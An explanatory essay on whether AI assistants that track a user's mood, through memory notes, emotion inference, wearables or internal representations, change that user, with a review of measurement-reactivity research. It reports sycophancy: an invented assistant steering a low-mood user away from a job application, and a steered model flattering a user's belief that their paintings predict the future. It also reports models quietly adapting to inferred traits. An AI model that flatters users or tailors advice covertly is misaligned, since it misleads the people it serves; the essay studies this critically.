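# Does an AI system that tracks a user's state change the user?

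## What tracking a user means, and how it could change the user

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini increasingly keep notes on their users. Some notes hold plain facts, like a job or a diet, and some concern how the person is doing. The *user state* is a person's mood, distress, loneliness, beliefs and preferences at a given time. The *state estimate* is what the system takes that state to be, whether it comes from the user's own report, an inference from a conversation, or an old note. Tracking means making such estimates repeatedly, or keeping one and using it later. Psychologists have worried for decades that measuring people changes them. The worry also applies to assistants, but their case is more complicated because, unlike a questionnaire, they reply to the user.

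Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant for help with an email to her landlord and mentions that she has had a bad week, in which she has slept poorly and snapped at her sister twice. The assistant fixes the email and adds "user has been feeling low" to her *user profile*, the stored summary that the system places in the model's input in later conversations. Three weeks later, she asks whether she should apply for a more senior job. The assistant weighs the pay against the extra hours, as it might have done without the note, but because of the note it also says that she has had a lot to deal with lately and that there is no harm in waiting for the next opening, and she doesn't apply.

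The woman is made up, but the note is plausible. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a real entry from a ChatGPT user's memory that begins "User has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". Entries about emotions are a minority in the paper's collection, and entries about wishes and goals are far more common. A note can easily outlast the mood it records, and the woman may have been fine again by the time she asked about the job. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's memory tends to record passing symptoms as lasting traits.

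### Four routes to the person

The tracking could have changed the user through the questions the system asked her, the things it told her, the changes it made to its replies, or the way the company trained the model.

The simplest way tracking could change the user is by *asking* her about her state. Suppose the assistant had asked her every evening how low she felt, from 0 to 100. Psychologists do much the same with *ecological momentary assessment* (EMA), also called experience sampling, in which people give short self-reports repeatedly in daily life, usually by phone. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* (Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke, 2024) describes the steps in answering: a person reads the question, thinks about what it means, checks her feelings and picks a response. She may also keep checking between prompts, especially once she knows what the next one will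 ask. It isn't obvious whether this extra attention would help her. Someone who is good at repairing a bad mood might catch it early, while someone who is bad at it might brood and feel worse. Trials of self-report have looked for effects in both directions. Answering the question could affect her even without an assistant or any estimate of her state, for example if she wrote the number on paper and threw it away every night.

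In the example, the user mentioned her bad week without being asked. This is a borderline case, because describing a mood to someone else involves some of the same steps as answering a question about it.

*Telling* covers what the user learns about the tracking. She might learn the result. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, describes a page where users can read and correct a summary of what the system has stored about them. If she reads there that she "has been feeling low", she may accept this as news about herself or object to it. Or she might learn only that the system is tracking her. In *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, French, Miles and colleagues (2021) advise researchers to treat knowing about a measurement, expecting one and hearing its result as possible influences on people, in addition to the measurement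 itself. They also point out that patients may answer in ways that make them look needy, so that they get services, or competent, so that they get on with their doctor. A user who knows that an assistant remembers her moods could similarly start choosing what to tell it so that she comes across a certain way.

This effect depends on the user's belief that she is being tracked, so it doesn't strictly require any tracking. A person who wrongly thinks that an app logs her mood could react just as much. The effect can also occur when the system asks her no questions. Wearable sensors, for example, collect data with almost no effort from the wearer. In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on personalised prevention in youth mental health*, Löchner, Bolivar and colleagues (2025) count this as an advantage for use with young people, but the wearer still generally knows that she is wearing a sensor.

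She got *different replies* when she asked about the job. OpenAI's announcement gives a harmless example of how this happens. It prints answers to the same request with and without memory, and memory turns a generic plan for a few days in Singapore into one built around wildlife photography and quiet dinners. If the profile records a mood instead of a hobby, the same mechanism can produce gentler or more cautious advice. The note influenced the reply, and the reply influences her as any advice would, whether or not she knows about the note.

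Whether that is good for her depends on the reply. One risk is *sycophancy*, which means telling users what pleases them while sacrificing accuracy or the model's own assessment. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic when three conditions all hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or an emotionally framed claim; the reply shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the reply less truthful, weakens its scrutiny or displaces a needed correction. Warmth alone does not count. Sympathy about her bad sleep would therefore not be sycophantic, but assuring her that she is right to hold back would be, if the model would otherwise have judged her a strong candidate.

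*Training* shapes a model's replies before a conversation begins. A company can adjust the model using people's reactions to earlier replies, such as ratings or whether they keep talking. If people in a low mood tend to reward soothing answers, training on their reactions will make such answers more common, without anyone at the company choosing this. Li and colleagues argue more generally that rewarding user satisfaction can favour rapport over truthfulness.

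The effects of training also reach the user as words on a screen, but they have a different cause and a different remedy from replies tailored to a user's profile. If the woman deletes her profile, "feeling low" disappears from the model's input, but whatever the model picked up in training stays. A company that trains one model for everybody also pools her reactions with those of many other users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of where sycophancy comes from, similarly treats preference data and optimisation separately from the personal context that a model receives.

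In an ordinary conversation, tracking can often affect a user by several routes at once. For example, an assistant might write, "You were feeling low last month. How are you now?" It is asking the user about herself, telling her its earlier estimate and that it kept it, and giving her a reply she would not have received without that record. Her answer then informs the next estimate. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, observe that users of a chatbot with memory are responding partly to a version of it that their own earlier conversations helped to create. This makes a *feedback loop* possible, in which the reply changes the user and that change affects the next estimate and reply. Whether small effects build up or die away in such a loop is a quantitative question that researchers can explore with simple models.

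### An estimate that stays silent

Suppose instead that the assistant had saved its line about her and nothing further had happened. Zaman and Hoque give an invented example of this kind, based on their real data. A user mentions their age, their occupation and a cognitive symptom. The visible reply contains no sensitive conclusion, but the system stores the details in memory without the user's knowledge. This is a privacy problem, but it doesn't change the user, because an estimate can't affect someone if it alters nothing they see or know about.

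The condition is strict, and it can stop holding at any time. The note may go unused for months until she opens the summary page or a reply draws on it. It is therefore more useful to ask which route is open than whether tracking changes people in general, because evidence about one route is only weak evidence about another. Even if daily mood questions had no effect on mood, an assistant that never asks but quietly adjusts its advice could still change the user.

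### What a change in the answers can mean

*Measurement reactivity* is a change in a person, or in the person's answers, that comes from measuring them. French and colleagues define it similarly, listing changes in behaviour, in emotions and in the data people provide about themselves. Changes in the data cause most of the difficulty in interpreting ratings. Suppose the woman does rate her lowness every evening, and her average falls from 64 in the first week to 50 in the fourth. At least three different things could cause that fall.

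She may feel better. In that case the user state has changed, which is what most people would assume on seeing the numbers.

Or she may feel the same and rate it differently, because her standard has moved. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After having renal colic, the extreme pain that a kidney stone can cause, the patient rates the same back pain at 3, because the patient now has a different idea of what 10 means. Researchers call this *response shift*, which Vanier and colleagues define as any observed change that is not fully explained by a change in the thing being measured. The term goes back to 1979, when George Howard and colleagues were puzzled by the results of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants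 rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course, yet said in interviews that it had done them good. Howard proposed that the course had changed their idea of what dogmatism is.

Repeated asking alone may be enough to cause a shift like this. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on an anxiety questionnaire in which people came to apply a higher standard for calling themselves anxious as they went through the items. Scores would then drift downwards even if no one had become calmer.

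The remaining possibility is that she has stopped paying attention. *Careless responding* means answering without properly reading or thinking about the question, so that the answers no longer reflect the person's state. *More than just noise* distinguishes it from social desirability, the wish to look good. Somebody trying to look cheerful still has to attend to the question. By the fourth week the woman may simply be tapping 50, the middle of the scale, to get rid of the notification, and for someone who started at 64 that would look just like recovery. Stone and colleagues mention interviews with participants in a study lasting many months, who said they had coped with the burden by answering fast, and whose answers had become more neutral.

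We can't tell from her ratings alone which of these happened. Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, note that when people's stress ratings fall over a week, researchers typically conclude that the stress fell, but that distinguishing this from a change in reporting requires an independent measure. For physical activity, a motion sensor on the thigh can record movement while the wearer reports on it, but there is no equivalent sensor for loneliness.

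### Why before and after is not enough

Even if her answers are careful and her standard is steady, so that she really does feel better in week four than in week one, the tracking may have had nothing to do with it. It started in a bad week, and people measured at an unusually low point will on average be closer to their usual selves later, whatever anyone does. This is called *regression to the mean*. Low moods also lift by themselves. *Statistical Issues in TBI Clinical Studies*, a paper on trials in brain injury, cites a meta-analysis of people with depression on waiting lists, whose symptoms fell by 10 to 15% over 2 to 20 weeks without treatment. Her circumstances may also have improved, for example if the landlord gave in. Some studies, though not all, also find that people report more negative feelings at the very start of a study than later, for no apparent reason.

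*Unravelling functional neurology*, a critical review of research on a chiropractic treatment, states that a study without a control group can report an outcome but not an effect.

Measuring the effect of tracking would require knowing how the same woman would have felt in week four without it, which nobody can observe. The nearest substitute within one person is to switch between tracked and untracked weeks in random order, which works only if the effect of a tracked week wears off before the next week begins. Researchers usually compare groups instead. A *randomised controlled trial* (RCT) assigns people to conditions by chance, so bad weeks, landlord problems and natural recovery should be about equally common in both groups, and researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. Suppose the tracked group falls from 64 to 50 and the untracked group from 64 to 52. Tracking then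 accounts for 2 points of the tracked group's 14-point fall, and the other 12 would have happened anyway.

To compare such results across different scales, researchers use the *standardised mean difference*, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. In symbols:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Here M₁ and M₂ are the group means, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the groups' scores. If both standard deviations are 20, the 2-point difference is an effect size of 0.1. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls these values arbitrary. It gives the example of an intervention that reliably reduces suicides, where an effect of 0.1 would matter a great deal.

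Who counts as "untracked" also depends on the route being studied. To study the effect of asking, the comparison group should be people whom nobody asks. To study the effect of different replies, it should be people who talk to the same assistant without a note in its input. Either group needs at least one measurement at the end to allow a comparison, so even these people are not entirely unmeasured. Some research designs deal with parts of this problem.

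Randomisation accounts for what would have happened without the tracking, but it leaves one of the earlier problems unsolved. Tracking can itself cause people to shift the standard they use when answering, or to answer carelessly, and these effects then appear only in the tracked group. A trial that relies on self-report alone can therefore show that tracking changed people's answers. To show that it changed how they felt, researchers need other evidence, such as what people went on to do.

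## How assistants estimate a user's state

The most direct way to estimate a user's state is to ask. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for everyday stress that asks at every session. The user writes a few lines about a recent stressful situation, then rates how pleasant, how activated and how much in control they feel. The system puts both in a message that the language model reads along with the chat. Users know what they answered but don't see this message. They give the same ratings again at the end of the session.

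Check-ins take effort, people can answer them carelessly, and the answers include only what a person notices and is willing to report. Developers therefore also use signals that users produce anyway.

### Words, voices and rings

An assistant can infer a user's mood from their wording with almost no extra work. Sometimes a developer requests an explicit estimate. For *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) built a talking robot that sent the conversation to GPT-4 after every three turns, with an instruction to name the user's most notable emotion. In an ordinary chat, nobody requests this. The model may just answer a sad message more gently, without producing a separate estimate that could be stored or shown.

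Assistants that process speech can also use tone of voice to estimate a user's state. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes UbiMyTherapist, a University of Ottawa system that combines tone with text and heart-rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats varies). The system offers support before the user asks.

The chatbot in the MEM-STRESS study also uses a body sensor, a smart ring that takes roughly 160 measurements a day of sleep, heart rate, movement and the like. These go into a time-stamped archive that the chatbot never reads directly. A simple rule compares the day before each session with the person's own average so far and writes a sentence about each difference of at least 5%. Before the conversation starts, a language model turns those sentences and a summary of earlier chats into a cautious paragraph about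 how the person may be doing. The chatbot is instructed to prefer the user's own account where it conflicts with that paragraph. Users see only what comes up in conversation, though the chatbot mentioned physical activity in 71.8% of sessions.

Some companies also run a separate classifier, a small model used only to flag certain conversations. Anthropic announced one in December 2025 that scans chats on Claude.ai for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with sources of human help. It can also flag fiction about suicide, so a flag doesn't necessarily mean the user is at risk. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would pass conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model. Users may notice either response, but a banner is much easier to notice than a change of model.

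### What the main assistants store

Most of these estimates can disappear when the chat ends. A user profile lasts longer, and the two companies whose assistants appeared in the opening example handle profiles differently.

ChatGPT has two kinds of memory. OpenAI introduced saved memories in 2024 and keeps them until the user deletes them. Since 2025, a background process has also drawn details from past chats, which it can later revise. In OpenAI's example, the system notes that the user is going to Singapore in July and later rewrites the note to say that the user went. The process can use the trip's dates to make that change, but it has much less evidence for updating a note about a low mood, which has no end date and which the user may never mention again after feeling better.

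On ChatGPT's memory summary page, users can also tell the system which topics to raise and when. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Claude writes notes during the chat in short files sorted by topic. Users can read, edit or delete each file, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Memory is on by default for individual users, but Claude stores sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics only if the user switches that on, and it shows a notice each time it does so. The announcement lists health but not mood, so it isn't clear whether "has been feeling low" would count. Each project has its own memory, which keeps a remark in one project out of the others.

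### From a face to a different reply

Aura, a research system for people who use a chatbot to learn something, shows the whole path from a signal to a changed answer (Schuchert and Holz, August 2026). It changes an explanation while the person is still reading it.

Aura films the user with a webcam, and a neural network turns a window of ten frames into probabilities for seven expressions: neutral, happy, sad, surprised, fearful, disgusted and angry. Detecting an expression such as disgust doesn't help much with explaining statistics, so Aura converts the probabilities into estimates of how engaged, confused, frustrated and bored the user is. Schuchert and Holz tuned the weights for this conversion on videos labelled with those states. Aura then smooths the estimates so that a blink isn't mistaken for a change of mood.

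Single readings are unreliable, so Aura keeps a running probability for each state and updates it by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a state ∝ (probability of the latest reading if the user is in that state) × (probability of the state before the reading)

Take some made-up numbers, with only two states. Aura starts out 80% sure that the user is engaged and gives confusion 20%. The camera then picks up a frown that is three times as likely from a confused reader as from an engaged one. The probability of confusion rises to 43%. A second frown takes it to 69%. (The real system also allows for users moving from one state to another between readings.)

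Aura then chooses what to do. It can carry on as before, or it can offer an analogy, give an example, acknowledge frustration, summarise or simplify. It picks the action a with the highest expected value:

a* = argmax Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

Here b(s) is the current probability of state s, the sum runs over the four states, and Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a when the user is in state s. Engagement counts as good, the other three states count as bad, and each intervention carries a small penalty. To estimate how users move between states, Schuchert and Holz had GPT-4o write 24,929 artificial teaching sessions, so Aura's assumptions about what helps a confused person come from a language model rather than from observing confused people.

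Once Aura has chosen a style, it swaps a small set of extra weights into the language model at the end of a sentence. The swap takes under 10 milliseconds, and the next sentence is in the new style. The system stores no raw video and uses its estimates of the user's state only for short-term adaptation.

Twenty people tried Aura. They knew about the camera, but when the researchers asked, nobody reported noticing a reply change partway through. They spent an average of 73 seconds on each interaction, compared with 100 seconds for the same language model without adaptation and 93 for GPT-4o, and quiz scores were about 90% in all three conditions. It isn't clear that reading faces saved the time. Aura's extra weights include ones for summarising and simplifying, which might shorten an interaction whenever they switch on. Testing a version that switched styles at random would have helped to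 settle this, but the researchers compared Aura only with models that didn't adapt.

### How often the estimates match what people report

Researchers can check an estimate against the person's own account. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who marked the emotions in their own posts from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts.

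The study scored the models and the human readers by F1, which combines precision (the share of a reader's labels that were right) and recall (the share of the author's labels that the reader found). A perfect reader scores 1. The models scored 0.40 on average, human readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The models did better than the similar readers because they found more of the emotions that authors had ticked, with a recall of 0.50 against 0.29. Both groups had a precision of 0.38.

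These scores probably understate what an assistant can do today. The models were from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a single post gives less information than a long conversation. Near misses are also common when there are 28 options to choose from. The comparison with people is harder to dismiss, and it implies that when a model misreads someone's mood from text, a human stranger would often have misread it too.

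Emotions aren't obviously easier to read in live conversation. In the robot study, 20 people each had two conversations and then reported what they had felt. The face-reading software was right 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. People concentrate when they talk to a machine, and the software classified their serious faces as disgusted or angry. Of the users who reported feeling attentive, it labeled 62.5% as disgusted. GPT-4, using only the words, was right 45% of the time, even though it had more emotions to choose from.

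When reading text, GPT-4 recognised 12 of 14 cases of happiness but missed seven of nine cases of calm and seven of eight cases of attention. People rarely say that they are calm, but they do tell stories about being frightened or sad, and Dragut and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to mistake the emotion in a story for the storyteller's current emotion. A tracking system that made this error would record too much distress, especially for people who like to talk about their past.

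Readings from wearables can also be wrong. *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System* describes a team of researchers who tested a stress chatbot on themselves, three of them while wearing sensors. When a car nearly hit one of the three, the sensor that should have reacted did not. Another regularly felt calm while the device showed high stress. Three people are too few to estimate an error rate, but the team concluded that it could not rely on the readings in real time.

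A poor estimate of the user's state may still be harmful, because a wrong estimate can change the assistant's reply as easily as a right one.

### Estimates inside the model

A language model can also represent the user's state without being instructed to. As it processes a message, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. Training rewards the model for predicting text, and a writer's mood helps predict what they will write next, so the hidden states very likely contain some information about that mood.

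Researchers look for such traces with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states. They run many labelled messages through the model, record the hidden states, and train the probe to predict the labels from those states alone, without changing the model. If the probe then works on new messages, the hidden states contain the information, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

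Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes to sort about 400,000 short texts into six emotions and "neutral". On Qwen3-8B, an open model, the probe was 81% accurate, where chance is 14%. Asking the same model to name the emotion gave 79%. For the smallest model, the probe reached 72% and asking gave 51%, so small models can hold information about emotion that they fail to put into words. The probes could still detect the user's original emotion hundreds of tokens (word pieces) into the reply, with anger and fear lasting longest. This could be partly because a reply to an angry message keeps referring to the anger.

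The 81% accuracy and the 0.40 F1 score don't conflict, because they measure different things. Another language model supplied the labels for the accuracy figures, so they show how well a probe agrees with that model. The F1 scores for social media posts compare readers' judgments with those of the people who wrote the posts.

To find out whether a model uses such information, researchers have to change the information and observe the effect. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with three open models in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They gave each model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as gender, income and emotional state. Then they trained a small add-on that compresses the model's hidden state into 128 numbers and feeds them to a copy of the model that was not given the conversation. They trained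 the add-on until the copy answered the questions as the original did. The 128 numbers then represent the user in a form that researchers can read and edit.

In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing the model's picture of the user towards a different answer changed its answers about the user in 78% of tests, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. The edits also changed what the model wrote when it wasn't asked about the user, such as which film it recommended. However, they changed 37% of the answers about other attributes too. The figures pool all 13 attributes, so they don't show how well an edit to mood alone would work.

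Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on text in which users state an attribute outright had F1 scores of 0.98 or above on similar text, but only about 0.4 on real conversations. A test in which the user announces "I am sad" may therefore reveal little about what a model infers from an ordinary request.

### Whose emotion is it?

Anthropic's interpretability researchers studied emotion in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). They had the model write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is a direction in the model's activity called an *emotion vector*.

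The model represents the user's emotion separately from the assistant's, but it distinguishes them by who is speaking rather than by the roles "user" and "assistant". Researchers varied the two speakers' emotions independently and found one set of representations for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. The two sets were nearly orthogonal, meaning that they had almost no direction in common. The current speaker is the user while the model reads the user's message, and the assistant while it writes the reply. The same pattern appeared when the speakers were just "Person 1" and "Person 2".

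The vectors are also mostly local, meaning they follow the emotion that matters for the current stretch of text. The researchers looked for a signal that tracks a character's mood throughout a conversation but found no convincing evidence of one. The model can still look back at earlier text when it needs to. The vectors also don't always reflect how the user feels. In one test, a user cheerfully reports that a dose of Tylenol has taken all their pain away. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active while the model was still reading the message. Someone using that vector to judge the user's mood would wrongly conclude that the user was frightened.

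The researchers also *steered* the model by adding vectors to its activity or subtracting them. Adding the vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test prompt, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the idea, but with "loving" added, it called the paintings a profound gift.

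The experiment's vectors came from stories and resemble the representation of the *present* speaker, which during a reply is the assistant. Steering them probably changed the warmth of the assistant's own tone without changing its estimate of the user. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model flatters people because it has detected that they are sad. To test that, researchers would need to steer the representation of the other speaker and measure sycophancy again. Other experiments test how stored profiles affect sycophancy.

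### Seeing the estimate and correcting it

Memory pages show users what an assistant has written down about them, but not what the model infers afresh from each message. A user who deletes "feeling low" may therefore get the same gentle treatment the next time they send a tired-sounding request. Holmov and colleagues report that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that leading models change their behaviour based on who they infer the user is but rarely mention it.

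*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat window with a panel that uses probes to display the model's current guesses about the user's age, gender, education and social class. Users could change a guess and see how the answers changed. In the study, participants liked seeing the guesses, used the panel to uncover biased answers, and felt more in control. The panel didn't cover mood, and users may find a guess about their mood harder to correct than one about their age.

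European law covers only some of these methods. The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, whoever deploys such a system must inform the people exposed to it, and stricter duties for high-risk systems are still to come. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it would cover Aura's webcam but not a chatbot that infers sadness from the meaning of typed words.

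## What reporting on oneself does to mood and behaviour

For more than forty years, psychologists have studied the side effects of asking people about themselves. Hardly any of their experiments involve AI. People fill in a questionnaire or tap a number on a phone, and the researchers look at what they do or feel afterwards. Because people get no reply, the experiments isolate the effect of asking fairly well. The studies of behaviour are much larger than the studies of mood.

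### Asking people what they will do

The question-behaviour effect is a change in what people do caused by asking them about it. In *The question-behaviour effect*, Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016) trace it to a 1980 experiment by Sherman, who asked some people to predict whether they would do certain things and did not ask others. Of the people who made a prediction, 31% later said they had done a socially desirable thing, compared with 4% of the rest. For an undesirable thing, the figures were 40% of those who made a prediction and 68% of the rest. Other researchers have since hoped to use the effect to get more people to give blood or go for health checks, because asking a question costs almost nothing.

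Effects as large as Sherman's are rare. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 published tests in which researchers asked people what they intended to do or thought they would do. The average effect was a standardised mean difference of 0.24. Other reviews found smaller averages. One, by Angela Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), covered only randomised trials on health, and Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) added ten newer trials to it in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*. Three members of Rodrigues's 2015 team discuss the disagreement with Wood's team in a commentary with the same title as Wood's paper (Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta, 2016).

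| Review | What the reviewers pooled | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 116 tests, any behaviour, randomised or not | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94 tests, any behaviour, randomised or not | 0.14 | 0.11 to 0.18 |
| Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015 review | 33 randomised trials, health only | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomised trials, health only | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |

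The interval is the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well. For something that people either do or don't do, a common conversion turns an effect size d into a ratio of odds:

odds ratio = e^(πd/√3)

Suppose half of all people would go for a health check if nobody asked them about it. An effect of 0.24 would raise that to about 61%, and an effect of 0.06 to about 53%. Any health service would be interested in the larger increase, but the smaller one would be hard to detect without thousands of participants.

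### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap comes from study design. Wilding and colleagues found an average of 0.20 in non-randomised studies but only 0.07 in randomised trials, which is close to the results of the two health reviews.

The measured effect also depends on whom the researchers counted. In seven studies from the same review, the effect was 0.42 when they counted only people who completed the questions, but 0.08 when they counted everyone assigned to the question group, including people who threw the questionnaire away. People who return a questionnaire about health screening are probably more likely to go to screenings anyway, so leaving out everyone else makes the questionnaire look far more effective than it is.

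The choice of behaviours explains a bit more. When Rodrigues and colleagues sorted their own trials into Wood's categories, the average effect was 0.14 for narrowly defined health behaviours and 0.05 for helping others, for example by giving blood. They also point out that Wood's team found larger effects in laboratories and among students, and suggest that the effect may be more of a nuisance in student experiments than a tool for public health.

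Another problem is *publication bias*, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published while others aren't. The risk is particularly high here because researchers often test the effect as a side question within a larger study and can easily leave it out of the paper if they find nothing. One way to estimate the bias is to look at small studies, whose results should scatter evenly around the average. If the weak results are missing on one side, a method called trim and fill adds hypothetical studies to restore the balance. This lowered Wood's average from 0.24 to 0.15 and Wilding's from 0.14 to 0.08. Some of the randomised health trials also combined the questions with other techniques for changing behaviour, so part of their effect may come from those techniques.

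Researchers can protect against publication bias by registering a trial, which means publishing the plan before they have results. Miles and colleagues found six registered trials, with about 59,000 participants in total. The average effect in these trials was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04), compared with 0.09 in the 37 unregistered trials.

By far the largest registered trial involved 39,538 people in the UK who were due for bowel cancer screening. Half received the standard letter, and half received the letter with a questionnaire about their intentions and feelings. In another, researchers asked 2,308 people about organ donation and 2,330 others only about things like their age. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, neither trial produced evidence that the questions affected what people did.

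These two results may be partly due to the choice of questions. Both questionnaires asked people how much they would regret not acting, and Wood and colleagues had already found that studies with such questions had an average effect of only 0.08, compared with 0.26 for the others. They suggest that people may take questions about regret as an attempt to manipulate them. The results of the six registered trials also varied more than chance would explain, so their average could hide a real effect in some settings. Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is probably real but small and inconsistent. The safest reading seems to be that written questions about health have an average effect of between zero and a few percentage points.

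Some researchers have advised against asking people about harmful behaviour such as drug use, because the questions might give them the idea. Wood's average for risky or undesirable behaviour was −0.05, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.13, so there was no clear change in either direction. Wilding's team found much the same for alcohol, but they also found increases in risky driving (0.37) and drug use (0.28), each based on only two tests. That is too few to establish a danger, but the averages near zero don't rule one out for every behaviour.

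### Asking people how they feel

Medical records show whether somebody went for bowel screening but not how happy they are, so researchers have to ask mood questions to test whether mood questions change mood. Many prompt everyone for a week or two and look for a trend, which could have other causes. A better design varies how often people have to answer, because if asking changes mood, asking more often should generally change it more.

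Ottenstein and colleagues randomly assigned 313 students to three or nine prompts a day for a week. Average mood barely moved, rising by 0.01 points a day on a seven-point scale, which is well within chance. Mood drifted up in about half the students and down in the rest. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, skill at repairing a bad mood didn't predict who would feel better or worse, even with nine prompts a day.

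*Emotional clarity*, meaning how sure people are about what they feel, did rise by 0.28 points over the week, but the difference between the two groups was small enough to be chance. Either three prompts a day are enough to produce the whole effect, or something other than the prompts caused it. The experiment can't show which, because it had no group that went without prompts. The measure is also imperfect. The students rated how easy it was to rate their mood and how certain they were of their ratings, and anybody who answers the same four questions for the twentieth time may find it easier from practice, without understanding their feelings any better.

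Eisele, Vachon and colleagues (2023) reported a similar two-week experiment in *A mixed-method investigation into measurement reactivity to the experience sampling method*. They assigned 151 students to three, six or nine prompts a day, with either 30 or 60 questions at each prompt. Positive feelings declined during the experiment, but the number of prompts and questions had no consistent influence on the changes, which weakens the case that answering the questions caused the decline.

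The researchers also interviewed 50 of the students, who said the study had made them more aware of their emotions. Yet the students' ratings of their own emotional awareness had gone down. A change in the standard they judged themselves by could explain both. Someone who starts paying attention to their feelings may realise how much they usually miss, and give themselves a lower score. This would resemble what happened in the course on dogmatism, whose participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards.

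Most earlier studies also found no change in mood. Ottenstein and colleagues list five that found no change in positive feelings and seven that found none in negative feelings. The exceptions tend to concern particular groups. In one study, happy mood declined among people who had attempted suicide, but not among people with mood disorders or healthy people. In an experiment by Conner and Reid, people with few signs of depression became happier when researchers asked them often, while those with many signs became happier when asked rarely.

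These exceptions matter because a harmful effect on a small group would hardly show in an average across healthy students. Such results also turn up by chance when researchers compare many subgroups, so they need repeating before anyone builds an app around them.

### Steps, meals and comparisons

Phone studies of behaviour have found somewhat more change. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies of reactivity* (Christlein, König and colleagues, 2022) collected 31 studies that measured people's health behaviour digitally in daily life. The seven studies it could pool showed small effects. About four-fifths of the 31 concerned physical activity, so the review reveals little about mood. The effects on activity may be brief. Toledo and colleagues cite a study in which women at risk of heart disease took about 800 extra steps on the first of ten days.

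*Does assessment alter responses?* (Macintyre, Heron and colleagues, 2021) kept the prompts constant and added a new topic partway through. In the study, 75 female undergraduates answered four surveys a day for 11 days. From the fifth day, the surveys also asked whether the women had been comparing their bodies with other people's, a habit that researchers have linked to eating disorders. After that, the women reported that they lost control over their eating less often and that their company was less pleasant. Questionnaires before and after the 11 days showed no significant change. The differences could also be due to the passing of time, because the new questions always came in the second part of the study.

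The longest of these studies, *Examining reactivity to intensive longitudinal ecological momentary assessment* (Cajita, Rathbun and colleagues, 2023), followed 132 people for a year. They answered an average of 1,062 surveys each about where they were, how they felt and whether they were eating. A survey typically took 20 seconds. The researchers varied how many surveys people received and checked whether those who completed more changed their eating habits more.

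More surveys didn't measurably change how much people deliberately restricted food. For every 100 additional surveys, the restriction score changed by −0.01 points on a 21-point scale, with an interval from −0.46 to 0.43. But all 132 people were in a weight-loss programme and had to record their food, exercise and weight every day. Their restriction score rose by about four points over the year. A 20-second survey may have added little to that self-monitoring, so the result doesn't show how the same surveys would affect someone who keeps no records.

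### When only the answers change

People may change how they answer even when their feelings stay the same. Stone and colleagues examined 22,531 prompts from 706 adults and found that the time people took to respond fell by 32% over a week, mostly during the first nine prompts. Practice explains some of this, since people learn where the buttons are. But in another study they describe, the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 surveys, which looks more like people losing interest.

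Toledo and colleagues asked 315 adults five times a day for a week how physically active they had been. Everyone wore a motion sensor, so the researchers could check the answers. They randomly assigned some participants to estimate their activity over the past two hours and the others over the past five minutes.

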